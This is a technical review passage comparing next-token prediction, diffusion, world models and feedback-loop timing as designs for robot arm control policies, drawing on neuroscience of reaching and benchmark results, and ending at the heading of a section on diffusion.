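# Next-token prediction, diffusion, world models and feedback loops as routes to embodied action

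## The four approaches and the terms needed to compare them

Embodied action is movement by a physical body, such as a robot arm, in response to what its sensors detect. Engineers traditionally built robot controllers from separate parts for perception, planning and motor control. In the last few years, many laboratories have instead trained single large neural networks that take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They borrowed the designs from systems that generate text, pictures and video. Some of these networks produce a movement piece by piece, as a chatbot produces a sentence. Others start from random noise and gradually turn it into a movement, as most image generators do to make pictures. A third group predicts what the camera will show next and derives the movement from that prediction. Some researchers think the choice among these designs matters less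 than the feedback loop around them, meaning the way new camera images reach the network and its output reaches the motors.

All four approaches have to act on images that are already out of date, because any network needs some time to turn an image into a movement. *What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a robot arm has to put a small cylinder into a cup while a person pulls the cup along on a rope. One camera was fixed in place and another was mounted on the arm's wrist. The researchers recorded 40 demonstrations in which the cup stood still and 75 in which an operator pulled it at varying speeds and in varying directions. When the cup is pulled, it keeps moving while the network computes, so the arm always acts on a position the cup has already left.

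### Policies, chunks and delays

A policy is a function that maps observations to actions. An observation is the input the policy receives at one moment, which here consists of the two camera images, the instruction, and the arm's readings of its own position. An action is one small command, such as a target position for the gripper. The demonstrations with the cup contain twenty actions per second.

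The policy in the cup experiment is π0.5, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which means that its developers took a network already trained on images and text and trained it to control robots. Li, Han and colleagues adapted it to the cup by behaviour cloning, adjusting the network until its actions matched those in the recorded demonstrations. Behaviour cloning copies the demonstrator's habits along with the skill. In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested policies trained on demonstrations with stationary objects and found that the policies moved the arm at nearly the same speed however fast the target moved.

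Most current policies for robot arms predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, rather than one action at a time. At twenty actions per second, a chunk of twenty covers one second of movement. Chunks keep the motion consistent and reduce the number of times the network runs. The arm can switch to a new chunk before finishing the current one, so researchers distinguish between the prediction horizon, which is the number of actions the network predicts, and the execution horizon, which is the number the arm executes before switching.

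Latency is the time between an observation and the first action based on it. A VLA can usually tolerate latency when nothing in the scene moves. For moving objects, *DynamicVLA* (2026) describes a "perception–execution gap" that can make the task fail after even a minor delay. Wen and colleagues measured the effect in simulation by having π0.5 set a bowl down on a plate moving at ten centimetres per second. The policy succeeded in 71.5% of runs with no latency and 40.5% with a latency of a tenth of a second. The same delay lowered success at picking a bowl off a moving cabinet only from 86.5% to 74.0%, so how much latency a robot can tolerate depends on the task.

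Latency is also only part of the problem, because the later actions in a chunk rest on an older image than the earlier ones do. Wen and colleagues therefore define observation staleness, the average time between capturing an image and executing an action computed from it. For a policy that stops the arm while it computes, staleness comes to

(H − 1)/2 + L

action steps, where H is the execution horizon and L is the latency in steps. In the bowl experiment the arm executed five actions per chunk and each action took 50 milliseconds, so a latency of 100 milliseconds is two steps. The average action then rests on an image four steps old, or 200 milliseconds, and in that time the plate moves two centimetres. Half of this staleness comes from the chunk itself. An infinitely fast computer would not remove it.

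This is where the feedback loop comes in. Control is closed loop when new observations change the actions still to come, and open loop when they do not. A policy that works in chunks is a mixture: it runs open loop while the arm carries out a chunk and closes the loop when the next one takes over. Leaving the loop open is hopeless once objects move quickly. *Intercepting the Future* (2026) reports that an open-loop VLA failed all thirty attempts at each of five real tasks with moving objects. But a version that replanned quickly also failed all thirty attempts at each task, so closing the loop more often is not automatically a cure. (The paper proposes a rival system, and its baselines may not have had the same care.)

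### What the chain rule claims

Next-token prediction rests on an identity from probability theory, the chain rule. For any sequence of items x₁ to xₙ,

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

The probability of a sequence equals the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. An autoregressive model learns these conditional probabilities and generates a sequence one item at a time, conditioning each on the items before it. In a language model, the items are tokens, which are entries in a fixed list of symbols that stand for pieces of text. Robot versions can use tokens that stand for small pieces of movement.

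Conditioning each action on the earlier ones helps keep the sequence consistent. Suppose that a demonstrator brought the cylinder to the cup from the left half of the time and from the right the other half, and that each movement takes two actions. A model that predicts the two actions independently will choose each side as often as the demonstrator did, but half of its outputs will start on one side and continue on the other. A model that follows the chain rule picks a side with the first action and then predicts a second action that fits it.

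The chain rule of probability holds for every probability distribution and for any ordering of the items. It therefore gives no reason to think that movement has a natural left-to-right structure, or that left-to-right generation must leave something out. If autoregressive models have a weakness in controlling bodies, it must have another cause, such as errors in the learned probabilities or the time it takes to compute them one after another.

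The rule also does not include new observations. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot, with the probability of each action in a chunk depending on the observations so far, the instruction, and the earlier actions in the chunk. The observations are the same for every action in the chunk, so the fifth action depends on the first four but not on where the cup has moved in the meantime.

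In *AR-VLA*, Hu, Zaech and colleagues (2026) criticise well-known robot models such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, which are called "autoregressive" but generate tokens in order only within one run of the network and then start afresh from the next image. Their own model continues one sequence of actions and arm positions over the whole task. Each new action depends on that history and on the latest image the vision network has finished processing, which may be several steps old. The term "autoregressive" therefore covers two quite different designs, and evidence against one need not count against the other.

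### Diffusion models and world models

A diffusion model turns random noise into an output over several denoising steps, each of which revises the whole output. In this report, the term includes flow matching, a closely related method that usually needs fewer steps.

A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, usually given an action. It does not choose the action, so Zhang, Zeng and Zhang (2026) argue in *From World Models to World Action Models* that it is not a policy until someone adds a planner or controller.

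"Diffusion" describes how a model produces its output, while "world model" describes what the output is about, so a model can fit both definitions. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples of a world model is a video predictor that works by diffusion.

Some recent robot policies also serve as world models. A world action model (WAM) is a policy, usually built on a video generator, that predicts future camera frames and actions together. In the scene with the cup, a WAM outputs arm movements, as a VLA does, and also predicts what the cameras will show as the cup moves.

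### Three separate choices

The four approaches involve three separate design decisions. The first is the order in which the model produces its output, for which "autoregressive" and "diffusion" are two options. The second is what the model predicts, which may be actions alone or future states as well. The third, which concerns the feedback loop, is when new observations enter. Kadam and Parsa (2026) separate these decisions in much the same way in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works. They place robot models on seven axes, three of which are the form of the action output, the model's other predictions and its execution in real time.

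The table lists systems for the combinations that researchers have built. Most entries follow Kadam and Parsa's descriptions. AR-VLA is from Hu and colleagues, and LingBot-VA is from *Causal World Modeling for Robot Control* by Li, Zhang and colleagues.

| System | Order of production | What it predicts | When new images enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2 | Autoregressive within each run | Actions | At each run, one to three times per second |
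| AR-VLA | Autoregressive across the whole task | Actions | Whenever the vision network finishes one, while the arm keeps moving |
| Diffusion Policy | Diffusion | Actions | Between chunks |
| π0.5 | Both: a short text subtask, then a chunk by flow matching | Actions | Between chunks |
| WorldVLA | Autoregressive | Future images and actions | Between chunks |
| Cosmos Policy | Diffusion | Future states and actions | Between chunks |
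| LingBot-VA | Both: chunk after chunk in order, flow matching inside each | Future video and actions | Between chunks, in place of the predicted frames |

LingBot-VA combines all four approaches. It is autoregressive because it generates chunks in order, each conditioned on the history so far. It is also a diffusion model because it generates the contents of each chunk by flow matching. It predicts video before it works out the actions, which makes it a world action model. After each chunk, it closes the feedback loop by storing the real camera frames in its memory in place of the predicted ones. Diffusion and world models are not competing alternatives, since "diffusion" describes how a model generates its output and "world model" describes what it predicts. Autoregression and diffusion are also not the only ways to generate actions. OpenVLA-OFT, a modified version of OpenVLA, uses neither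 and computes all the actions in a chunk in parallel.

The last column is the least settled because much of what it describes depends on how the model is run. Li, Han and colleagues took trained policies and changed only how many actions the arm executed from each chunk. They also compared synchronous execution, in which the arm stands still while the network computes the next chunk, with asynchronous execution, in which the arm keeps carrying out the current chunk during that computation. Wen and colleagues tested three VLAs under both kinds of schedule. The same trained network can therefore respond faster or slower depending on how its actions are executed.

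Independent choices can still constrain each other through the computation they require. Video contains far more data than a list of arm positions, and denoising it takes time, so a model that predicts video tends to run less often and act on older images. DreamZero, a WAM with 14 billion parameters, reached about seven runs per second only after its developers had made it 38 times faster. A difference in performance between a WAM and a small VLA may therefore be due to latency, and experiments that do not control for latency provide little evidence about either design.

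### Four positions and where they part

Each of the approaches has defenders, and their positions come down to a sentence each.

- Hu and colleagues hold that a robot should predict its next pose from the course of its movement so far, as a language model predicts the next word from the text so far.
- Cheng Chi and colleagues, who introduced Diffusion Policy in 2023, hold that a policy should denoise a whole stretch of movement at once, because a situation often allows several good movements and denoising can represent them all.
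- Li, Zhang and colleagues hold that a robot should first predict how the scene will change and then infer the action that fits, because a policy that maps images straight to actions has to learn vision, physics and motor control from a single training signal.
- Li, Han and colleagues hold that a robot's ability to react depends on how it executes its policy as much as on the policy itself.

Li, Han and colleagues claim that the loop matters as much as the generator, based on one family of policies and a small set of tasks. The slogan that the loop matters more is a stronger claim and needs further evidence.

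One system can combine all four approaches, so much of the apparent conflict between them disappears, but three disagreements remain. One is whether producing actions from left to right is itself a disadvantage when controlling a body. Those who think it is can argue that serial computation takes time and that an autoregressive model does not go back to revise an item it has already produced. Hu and colleagues reply that a continuing sequence is what makes a movement smooth, and that it lets the arm keep moving while the slower vision network catches up.

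Another disagreement is about whether to stop denoising early. Denoising takes time that the arm lacks, so it would help if a partly denoised prediction were good enough to act on. Li, Zhang and colleagues train the part of LingBot-VA that produces actions to work from partly denoised video, on the hypothesis that control does not need a sharp picture. This might fail in the scene with the cup, because a blurred forecast could show that the cup is heading left but not where its rim will be, and the cylinder has to clear the rim.

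The remaining dispute is over whether predicting the future makes a robot more robust than acting on the current observation and looking again soon. Li, Zhang and colleagues blame the fragility of VLAs on their lack of an explicit model of physical change. Li, Han and colleagues tested a modest remedy by giving π0.5 cues about how objects had been moving and training it to predict what the target would look like a few steps later. This improved performance with cubes on a conveyor belt but worsened it with a rolling can. The experiment is a weak test of world models because the network never had to forecast the whole scene, but it shows that information about motion does not always help.

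## Why a body may have to act before it has finished perceiving

Stopping a denoising process early is worthwhile only if bodies have to move on incomplete information. The usual claim is about percepts, meaning what a system currently represents about its surroundings based on its senses. An early percept is often coarse, with little detail and several possibilities left open. For example, a walker who registers only "something long and thin on the path" may have to jump before finding out whether it is a snake or a stick. Research on animals and on computer vision supports this picture, though the findings do not all support the same version of it.

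### Coarse percepts in animals

The best-known example comes from the neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux, who studied rodents that had learned to fear a sound. He traced two routes to the amygdala, a brain structure that helps produce fear responses. Both pass through the thalamus, a relay for signals from the senses. One runs straight to the amygdala, while the other goes through the cortex, which analyses the sound in more detail. In a passage that *Wired to Connect* reproduces, LeDoux calls the direct route "quick and dirty". It supplies only a crude representation of the sound, but it lets the animal begin to respond before it fully knows what the sound is.

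Other researchers extended the idea to human vision. In some people with damage to the visual cortex on both sides of the brain, the amygdala still responds to fearful faces. *An auditory "low road" for threat processing in humans* reports that it does so mainly when the pictures contain coarse detail.

*I'll take the low road* reports that Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs consider the distinction between a "low road" and a "high road" far too simple because it ignores how intricately the cortex communicates with the pulvinar, the part of the thalamus on the supposed visual shortcut. They also cite a patient with damage to the amygdala on both sides who processes fearful faces normally. *The Language, Tone and Prosody of Emotions* presents this as evidence that the brain can prioritize emotional stimuli without the amygdala. *How plausible is a subcortical account of rapid visual recognition?*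 finds no convincing evidence that the shortcut explains rapid object recognition in primates. *A multi-pathway hypothesis for human visual fear signaling* reviews some functional evidence for two routes in humans, but also describes several parallel routes that may differ in speed. On this view, partial information can still arrive early without a single crude, fast channel for emergencies.

Moshe Bar gives the coarse percept a different role, guiding recognition. In his account, set out in *Predictive Feedback and Conscious Visual Experience*, a blurred version of the image travels quickly to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes. There it activates a few guesses about what the object might be, which narrow the search in the areas that recognise objects. Bar's team tested this by flashing pictures of objects between two masking patterns while recording the magnetic fields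 of volunteers' brains. Activity that distinguished recognised from unrecognised pictures peaked in the orbitofrontal cortex 130 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and 50 milliseconds later in the recognition areas. Blurred pictures, but not pictures with only fine detail, also produced coupled activity between early visual areas and the orbitofrontal cortex at about 85 milliseconds, and between the orbitofrontal cortex and the recognition areas at about 135.

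These timings fit perception that starts coarse and gains detail, but they don't show that anyone acted on the coarse stage. The volunteers took about 900 milliseconds to respond to the masked pictures they recognised. When judging whether a picture showed a real object, they were right in 71% of trials with blurred pictures and 90% of trials with pictures that had only fine detail.

### Movements that change course

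Reaching experiments come closer to supporting the claim, because the hand is already moving while perception improves. When people look and point at a small target off to one side, their eyes jump to it after about 200 milliseconds and their hand starts moving 50 to 100 milliseconds later. The brain therefore starts preparing the hand movement while the target is still at the edge of the visual field, where vision is poor.

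In 1986, Goodale, Pélisson and Prablanc tested reaching with a double-step task. *Automatic online control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping* (Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues, 2013), a review that Pélisson and Prablanc co-wrote, describes the design. In some trials the target jumped slightly nearer or farther during the eye movement, when the brain suppresses part of its visual input. The apparatus hid the hand as soon as it moved. No participant reported a jump, yet the hand's landing point shifted by the same distance as the target, and the movement took about as long as usual.

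In 1992 Prablanc and Martin repeated the task with a target that jumped sideways, and timed the correction. The hand began to change course about 142 to 167 milliseconds after the jump. Movements to a stationary target lasted 420 milliseconds on average, and the correction added only 65 to 80 milliseconds. But the hand needs some time to correct its course. Gaveau and colleagues cite an experiment in which movements lasted only 210 milliseconds and no correction appeared. In another experiment, participants corrected for at least 88% of a jump that happened as the hand set off, but at most 40% of one that happened when the hand was moving fastest.

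The correction is also hard to suppress. In a 2000 study that Gaveau and colleagues describe, Day and Lyon asked participants to point to the side opposite the target's jump. The hand first veered towards the target, before the deliberate response, which took about 200 milliseconds. When participants only had to follow the target, the hand responded in about 125 milliseconds.

A companion study from 1986, *Visual control of reaching movements without vision of the limb*, suggests that waiting for a good percept does not make a movement more accurate. Prablanc, Pélisson and Goodale found that pointing was about three times more accurate when the target stayed visible throughout than when it vanished shortly after the hand set off. Gaveau and colleagues report that participants in one condition, who had to move their eyes to the target before pointing, made larger errors than those who started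 on the poor early signal and corrected on the way.

All these corrections could draw on a fresh look at the target, though, so they are evidence for closing the feedback loop but don't show that a body acts while still processing what it has already seen. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) separated these two effects in *Changes of mind in decision-making*. Three participants watched a cloud of flickering dots, some drifting left or right, and moved a handle to a target on the matching side. The dots vanished when the handle left its starting position, and participants had to complete the movement in 300 to 700 milliseconds.

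In some trials the hand set off towards one target and then swerved to the other, although there was nothing new to see. Most of these swerves corrected a mistake, and all three participants were more accurate at the end of the movement than at the start. Resulaj and colleagues attribute the swerves to sensory and motor delays, which they put at 300 to 400 milliseconds in total. Recordings from monkeys suggest a sensory delay of about 220 milliseconds and a motor delay of about 80. The last few hundred milliseconds of dots therefore came too late for the initial choice, but the brain could still use them during the movement. Random fluctuations in the dots support this explanation, because just before a swerve they tended to favour the side where the hand ended up.

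Their model also puts a price on deciding early. Noisy evidence accumulates from zero until it reaches a bound at +B for one direction or −B for the other. If evidence for the correct direction builds up at an average rate μ, and the noise has a variance of one per second, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2μB))

mean decision time = (B/μ) · tanh(μB)

With μB = 1, the initial choice is right 88% of the time. Doubling B raises this to 98% but makes the decision take about two and a half times as long. In the model, evidence continues to accumulate after the initial choice, and the choice reverses if the total reaches a further bound on the other side before a deadline. A hasty start therefore does less harm when the movement can still change. Resulaj and colleagues point out that eye movements can't change course in this way.

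Late evidence does not explain every change of mind. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, found changes when no further evidence was available after the initial decision, mostly in trials where that decision had been slow. But *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* used a similar task with four participants and replicated the basic result that changes of mind tended to improve accuracy.

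### The same problem for a machine

In computer science, an anytime algorithm is a procedure that has a usable answer whenever you stop it. The answer normally improves the longer the procedure runs. For example, a route planner might find a route almost at once and spend the remaining time shortening it. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) traces the idea to older research on planning with limited computing resources.

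An anytime algorithm helps when time is limited, but the world keeps moving while it runs. Suppose a cup moves at 0.5 metres per second, and a robot can locate it to within 1 centimetre after 300 milliseconds of computation, but only to within 5 centimetres after 75. The cup moves 15 centimetres in 300 milliseconds and 3.75 centimetres in 75. If the arm reaches for the place where the camera saw the cup, the coarse estimate is better, because the error can be as large as 16 centimetres with the fine estimate but only 8.75 with the coarse one.

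The result reverses if the robot can aim at where the cup will be. If it knows the cup's velocity to within 10%, the motion adds at most 1.5 centimetres of error over 300 milliseconds and about 0.4 centimetres over 75, which brings the total to 2.5 centimetres for the fine estimate and 5.4 for the coarse one. An early, coarse percept therefore helps a body more when the scene is hard to predict, as it is with a cup on a rope in somebody's hand.

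Li, Wang and Ramanan built a benchmark that measures this trade-off. A conventional test compares a detector's output for a video frame with what that frame shows, however long the output took. Their streaming test compares the true state of the world at each moment with the latest output available by then:

L_streaming = L({(yᵢ, ŷ_φ(tᵢ))})

Here yᵢ is the true state at time tᵢ, φ(tᵢ) picks out the last output finished before tᵢ, and L is the task's usual error measure. *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022) describes a slow detector whose output for frame 1 is scored against the true state at frame 3, and which produces no result for frame 2.

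The test data were videos of city traffic at 30 frames per second. Average precision, a standard score for object detection, fell from 38.0 in the conventional test to 6.2 in the streaming test. Tracking objects, forecasting their positions and choosing more carefully which frames to process raised the score to 17.8. With a simulated infinite supply of processors, it reached 20.3. Li, Wang and Ramanan infer that the difficulty is fundamental whatever the hardware. That inference is too strong, because the simulation ran more jobs in parallel without making any single job faster.

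They also found that the best detector for streaming was neither the fastest nor the most accurate. Sometimes it worked better to leave the processor idle until a fresh frame arrived, because a frame already waiting would soon be out of date. *DaDe* (2022) warns that StreamYOLO, a detector that predicts the next frame, can break down when processing takes longer than one frame, because it can only forecast one step ahead.

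### The argument against next-token prediction

These ideas suggest an argument against controlling a body with next-token prediction. The version below is a reconstruction, and perhaps no single author holds all of it. "Refinement" means repeatedly revising one whole estimate to make it more detailed or more certain.

1. To act in time in a changing scene, a body often needs a usable coarse estimate before a detailed one is ready.
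2. A model that generates one token after another offers no such estimate.
3. A model that works by refinement does.
4. So, other things being equal, refinement suits embodied action better.

A controller might need 300 milliseconds to produce a movement of eight tokens but have to act after 75. If it generated tokens from left to right at a steady pace, it would have two finished tokens and nothing for the other six, whereas denoising would give it a noisy version of the whole movement.

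Premise 1 has to be about partial estimates. If it required only some answer in time, any model that finished fast enough would satisfy it, autoregressive or not. Premise 2 assumes that early tokens describe only the beginning of the output. But the chain rule allows any order, so a next-token model could produce tokens for a rough outline first, though how well this works is an empirical question. Premise 3 requires a half-refined estimate to be good enough to act on, not just to cover the whole movement.

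### Three things a system might refine

Another problem is that the biological evidence for premise 1 is mostly about percepts, while the output in premises 2 and 3 could be a percept, a predicted future or an action. The argument works only if the model refines the same kind of output that the body needs early.

Refining a percept means working out more precisely what is there. In the dot experiment, the brain was still working out which way the dots had been drifting after the hand had started to move. A robot that stopped refining its percept early would have a rough idea of where the cup is.

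A predicted future describes where the cup will be. Li, Wang and Ramanan note that if planning a movement takes a further time η, a perception system should estimate the world at time t + η instead of t. LingBot-VA's partly denoised video is a coarse estimate of this kind, and it can be blurred even if the latest camera image was sharp.

A person can change an action without perceiving the target any differently. In *Changes of Mind after Movement Onset*, Cos, Pezzulo and Cisek (2021) had people reach for a rectangular target that offered different rewards at different points, and mechanically perturbed their movements. They found that changes of mind depended on the state of the motor system. Pushing an arm off course reveals nothing new about the target, but it can make a different part of the target easier to reach.

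Diffusion Policy refines actions through denoising. If a robot arm is reaching for a cup and the cup moves, extra denoising steps can give the arm a cleaner path to the cup's old position, but they cannot detect that the cup has moved. AR-VLA does not refine its actions, but it can use new images to redirect the arm during the movement.

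## The case for next-token prediction

Language models learn to write by predicting the next token, and the most direct way to build a robot policy is to keep that training method and add movements to what the model predicts. Supporters argue that token sequences can represent any kind of movement, and that a robot trained this way benefits from what the network learned from text and images on the web. Some add that keeping a whole task in one sequence gives the robot a memory. But movements vary continuously, so designers first have to convert them into tokens, and early methods did this badly.

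### Turning movement into tokens

*RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) described the first VLA, developed at Google DeepMind. Each of its actions consists of eight numbers. Six describe how far the gripper should move and rotate, one describes how far it should open, and one signals whether the task is over. RT-2 divides the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins and uses the bin's number as a token. If an action can move the gripper up to 5 centimetres in either direction, each bin is about 0.4 millimetres wide. In one version, the researchers made room for these tokens by reassigning the 256 least used entries in the language model's vocabulary.

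*OpenVLA* (2024) presents an open-source model that uses nearly the same scheme. Its bins cover only the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data, so a few extreme movements don't make every bin wider.

Binning produces many tokens when a robot moves at a high control rate. An arm with seven values per action and 50 actions per second needs 350 tokens for one second of movement. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed in a simple experiment in *FAST* that high sampling rates also make learning harder. They trained a small network to predict a smooth curve through four given points, sampled at 25 to 800 positions. The curves were no more complicated at the higher rates, but the error rose steeply until the network just repeated the first value. When samples are close together, each is almost the same as the last, so a network can get a good training score by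 copying the previous one.

Their solution, FAST, compresses the movement first, much as the JPEG format compresses a photograph. It applies a discrete cosine transform to each of the arm's values separately. If a chunk contains the values a₀ to a_{H−1}, the transform computes, up to a scaling factor,

C_k = Σₜ aₜ · cos(π(t + ½)k / H)

for each k from 0 to H − 1. The coefficients with low k describe the overall shape of the movement and those with high k describe sudden changes. For example, the steady movement 0, 1, 2, 3 has coefficients 6, −3.15, 0 and −0.22. Rounding gives 6, −3, 0, 0, and reversing the transform gives roughly 0.1, 0.9, 2.1, 2.9. Two numbers have replaced four at the cost of a small error. FAST then lists the coefficients with the low frequencies first and merges common combinations into single tokens, using a method that language models use for common strings of letters.

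Pertsch and colleagues report results for a two-armed robot that takes 50 actions per second, with 14 values per action. One second of movement takes 700 tokens with binning and 53 on average with FAST. That is about 27 per arm, so the 350 numbers in the example above would probably shrink to around 30 tokens. For a single arm at 20 actions per second, FAST reduced the count from 140 to 28. The number of tokens depends little on the control rate because sampling the same movement more often adds little information.

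Policies trained on binned actions made no progress at clearing a table or folding T-shirts, but the same networks learned both tasks when trained on FAST tokens. Newer methods learn their tokens from data instead of using a fixed transform. *FASTer* (2025) also generates tokens in blocks to save time, and *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its tokens to preserve the physical ordering of movements.

### What a sequence of tokens can represent

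Since the chain rule holds for every probability distribution, an autoregressive model can in principle represent any distribution over tokenised movements. This matters when there are several good movements. A network trained to output a single best value may learn the average of going left and going right around an obstacle, and drive the arm straight into it. A token model assigns a probability to each of the 256 bins, so it can give high probability to a bin on the left and another on the right, and almost none to those between. Diffusion models can also represent both options, but in principle they have no advantage over tokens.

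But this only shows what a model could represent, not what it will learn. In the curve experiment, binned tokens could represent the right answer at every sampling rate, but the model still failed to learn it. Tokenisation also loses some precision, which training cannot recover.

### One objective for words and movements

Once movements are tokens, the same training objective covers text and action. The loss is

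L = −Σⱼ Mⱼ log p(xⱼ₊₁ | x₁, …, xⱼ)

where the x's are the tokens, including those that represent images, and Mⱼ is 1 if the model should learn to predict the next token and 0 if it shouldn't. A caption and a recorded arm movement can appear in the same batch of training data, and the network needs no new parts. It can also produce words and movements in one sequence. Brohan and colleagues trained a version of RT-2 to write a short plan before its action tokens. When the instruction was to bring the user a drink, it wrote that it would pick up a can of 7up and then generated the movement.

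The main claimed benefit of pretraining on web data is that knowledge from the web carries over to the robot. On tasks from its training data, RT-2 did about as well as RT-1, an earlier policy without this pretraining. With unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time and RT-1 32%. On instructions that required knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a can to a picture of a particular celebrity, the best version of RT-2 scored 60% and RT-1 17%.

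That comparison is weaker than it looks because the largest RT-2 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as RT-1. In a better test, the network stayed at 5 billion parameters and only the training changed. Success on unfamiliar tasks was 9% when training started from scratch and 42% when it started from the pretrained network. Training on web data alongside the robot data raised success only to 44% at this size, but from 52% to 63% in a 55-billion-parameter network.

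The knowledge that carries over from web data is mostly about which object to handle and where to put it. Brohan and colleagues report that RT-2 learned no new motions from the web and did badly at wiping with a towel or grasping objects by the handle. Kadam and Parsa note a similar limit in π0.5, where web data helped with unfamiliar objects but had no statistically significant effect on overall success.

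A policy with a diffusion module can also start from a pretrained network, so a stronger argument for tokens is that training with them does less damage to what the network learned in pretraining. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg et al., 2025) examines π0, an earlier model from Physical Intelligence that produces movements by flow matching in a separate module. That module starts with random weights, and the researchers argue that its early training signals disrupt the pretrained network. In one example, someone told a robot running π0 to put a spoon in a bin, and it picked up a piece of rubbish instead. π0-FAST, which uses tokens, followed the instruction but moved slowly. Pertsch and colleagues also found that π0-FAST followed instructions more closely than π0, and that it matched π0's overall performance with a fifth of the computing time for training.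 Physical Intelligence developed both models, so these comparisons are less likely than most to favour one design because its developers neglected the other.

### A sequence that continues between chunks

Most VLAs act on the current observation alone, according to Kadam and Parsa, who complain that RT-2, OpenVLA and π0-FAST "do not autoregress across time". A task that Hu and colleagues designed shows the problem. A robot has to cover a battery with one cup and then stack a second cup on top. Once the battery is out of sight, the image shows two cups but not which one the robot should pick up, so a policy that uses only the current image has to guess.

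AR-VLA models a whole task as one sequence:

p(actions) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | Φ(vᵢ, l), a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, s₁, …, sₜ₋₁), with i ≤ t

Here aₜ is an action, s is the arm's state, l is the instruction, and Φ(vᵢ, l) is the vision-language network's output for the latest image it has finished processing. The model has two parts that run at different speeds. The vision-language network, with 3 billion parameters, processes images, and each new result replaces the previous one in memory. An action module with 300 million parameters keeps a record of recent actions and arm positions. The module runs once per action, using this record and the latest visual result. It then adds the new action to the record, drops the oldest entry and starts on the next action without waiting for another image.

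The module has to account for the age of each visual result, so each result includes the number of the step at which the camera took the image, and the module subtracts that number from the current step. It treats an image that is five steps old the same way at step 25 as at step 500, so the model can be trained on short recordings and still run for a long time.

Hu and colleagues first train the action module on movements without images, then connect it to the vision-language network. In this second stage, they randomly hide 60% of the past from the module. When they hid nothing, the model made the smallest errors on recorded data but failed every simulated trial, because it relied on its own history instead of the images.

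The table compares AR-VLA with other policies. Hu and colleagues used their own versions of π0.5 and π0-FAST, with the same size and vision-language network as AR-VLA. For the block, cube and peg tasks, they used a smaller autoregressive policy adapted from ACT, which predicts chunks without diffusion.

| Test | Autoregressive policy | Other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Four simulated tasks, success | 61.5% | CogACT 52.1%, π0.5 51.0%, π0-FAST 49.0%, OpenVLA 1.0% |
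| Five real tasks, average progress | 89% | π0.5 80%, π0-FAST 71%, OpenVLA 64% |
| Pushing a T-shaped block in simulation, success | 60.4% | Diffusion Policy 65.2%, ACT 52.0% |
| Transferring a cube in simulation, human demonstrations, success | 67.3% | ACT 50.0%, Diffusion Policy 10.0% |
| Inserting a peg in simulation, human demonstrations, success | 6.7% | ACT 20.0%, Diffusion Policy 1.7% |
| Stacking cups over the battery, average progress | 81.2% | Flow matching 43.8% |

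These results show that the design is competitive, but not that it is generally better. With 96 trials per model, the lead over π0.5 in the four simulated tasks is only about one and a half standard errors. The 89% that Hu and colleagues report as a success rate in the real tasks includes partial credit, such as a quarter of a point for reaching the object. The real robot received a new visual result only once every four actions, or every 0.8 seconds, and the objects did not move by themselves. AR-VLA might keep an arm moving smoothly while a person pulls a cup away on a rope, but this experiment does not test whether it would reach the cup.

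The evidence for memory is stronger. On the battery task, AR-VLA scored 81.2% with a history of 40 steps and 56.3% with only 4, so the longer history itself seems to help. With just 16 training demonstrations, though, the exact figures may not mean much. In a second test, a robot had to push a block to two goals in either order and remember which one it had already reached. The autoregressive policy completed 66.7% of this task, and neither ACT nor Diffusion Policy got above 44%. However, a diffusion model can keep a history too, as LingBot-VA does. The results therefore support keeping a continuous sequence over time, but provide little evidence about how a model should generate each part of it. One drawback of a running history is that a bad action becomes part of the input for later ones.

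AR-VLA also lacks one advantage of discrete tokens, the ability to represent two equally good next actions. Its "tokens" are whole actions made of continuous values. This avoids the loss of precision from binning, but the module outputs one definite action instead of probabilities over a list. Its history can keep it on course after it has started to go left or right, but does not help it choose between the two.

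### Where robots still use tokens

Flow-matching modules are now the default for producing movements in the most advanced VLAs, according to Kadam and Parsa. Driess and colleagues say these modules are added because tokens limit the precision of movements and are slow to generate one by one. On the same graphics card, π0-FAST takes about 750 milliseconds to produce one second of movement and π0 takes about 100. π0-FAST has to generate 30 to 60 tokens with a network of 2 billion parameters, while π0 needs ten denoising steps in a module of 300 million.

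Network size explains only part of this gap. Hu and colleagues gave their version of π0-FAST a 300-million-parameter module, and it still took 745 milliseconds to produce four actions. Their flow-matching module took 267 milliseconds for a chunk of four. AR-VLA's action module, which runs once per action, took 29 milliseconds per run. Autoregressive control is therefore slow mainly when each action takes many tokens, and a model that produces a whole action at each step can be faster than diffusion.

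*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes OpenVLA-OFT, which also doesn't use diffusion. It replaces OpenVLA's action tokens with a layer that outputs continuous values. Kadam and Parsa report that OpenVLA-OFT raised average success on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, from 76.5% to 97.1% and produced actions 26 times as fast. It also changed several other things, including how many actions it predicts at once, so the improvement can't be credited to continuous values alone.

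Researchers still work on models that use action tokens at run time; *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026), for example, deals with π0-FAST. But the strongest evidence for tokens now comes from their use in training. Driess and colleagues train the main network to predict text and FAST tokens while a smaller module learns to produce continuous movements by flow matching. They block the module's training signal from changing the main network, and only the module controls the robot at run time. In a table-clearing task, π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to perform about as well as their model. π0-FAST performed well but took twice as long to clear the table.

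Good compression explained only part of the advantage. When Driess and colleagues replaced FAST with simple binning during training, the policy got worse but still did better than one trained on continuous movements alone.

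## The case for diffusion

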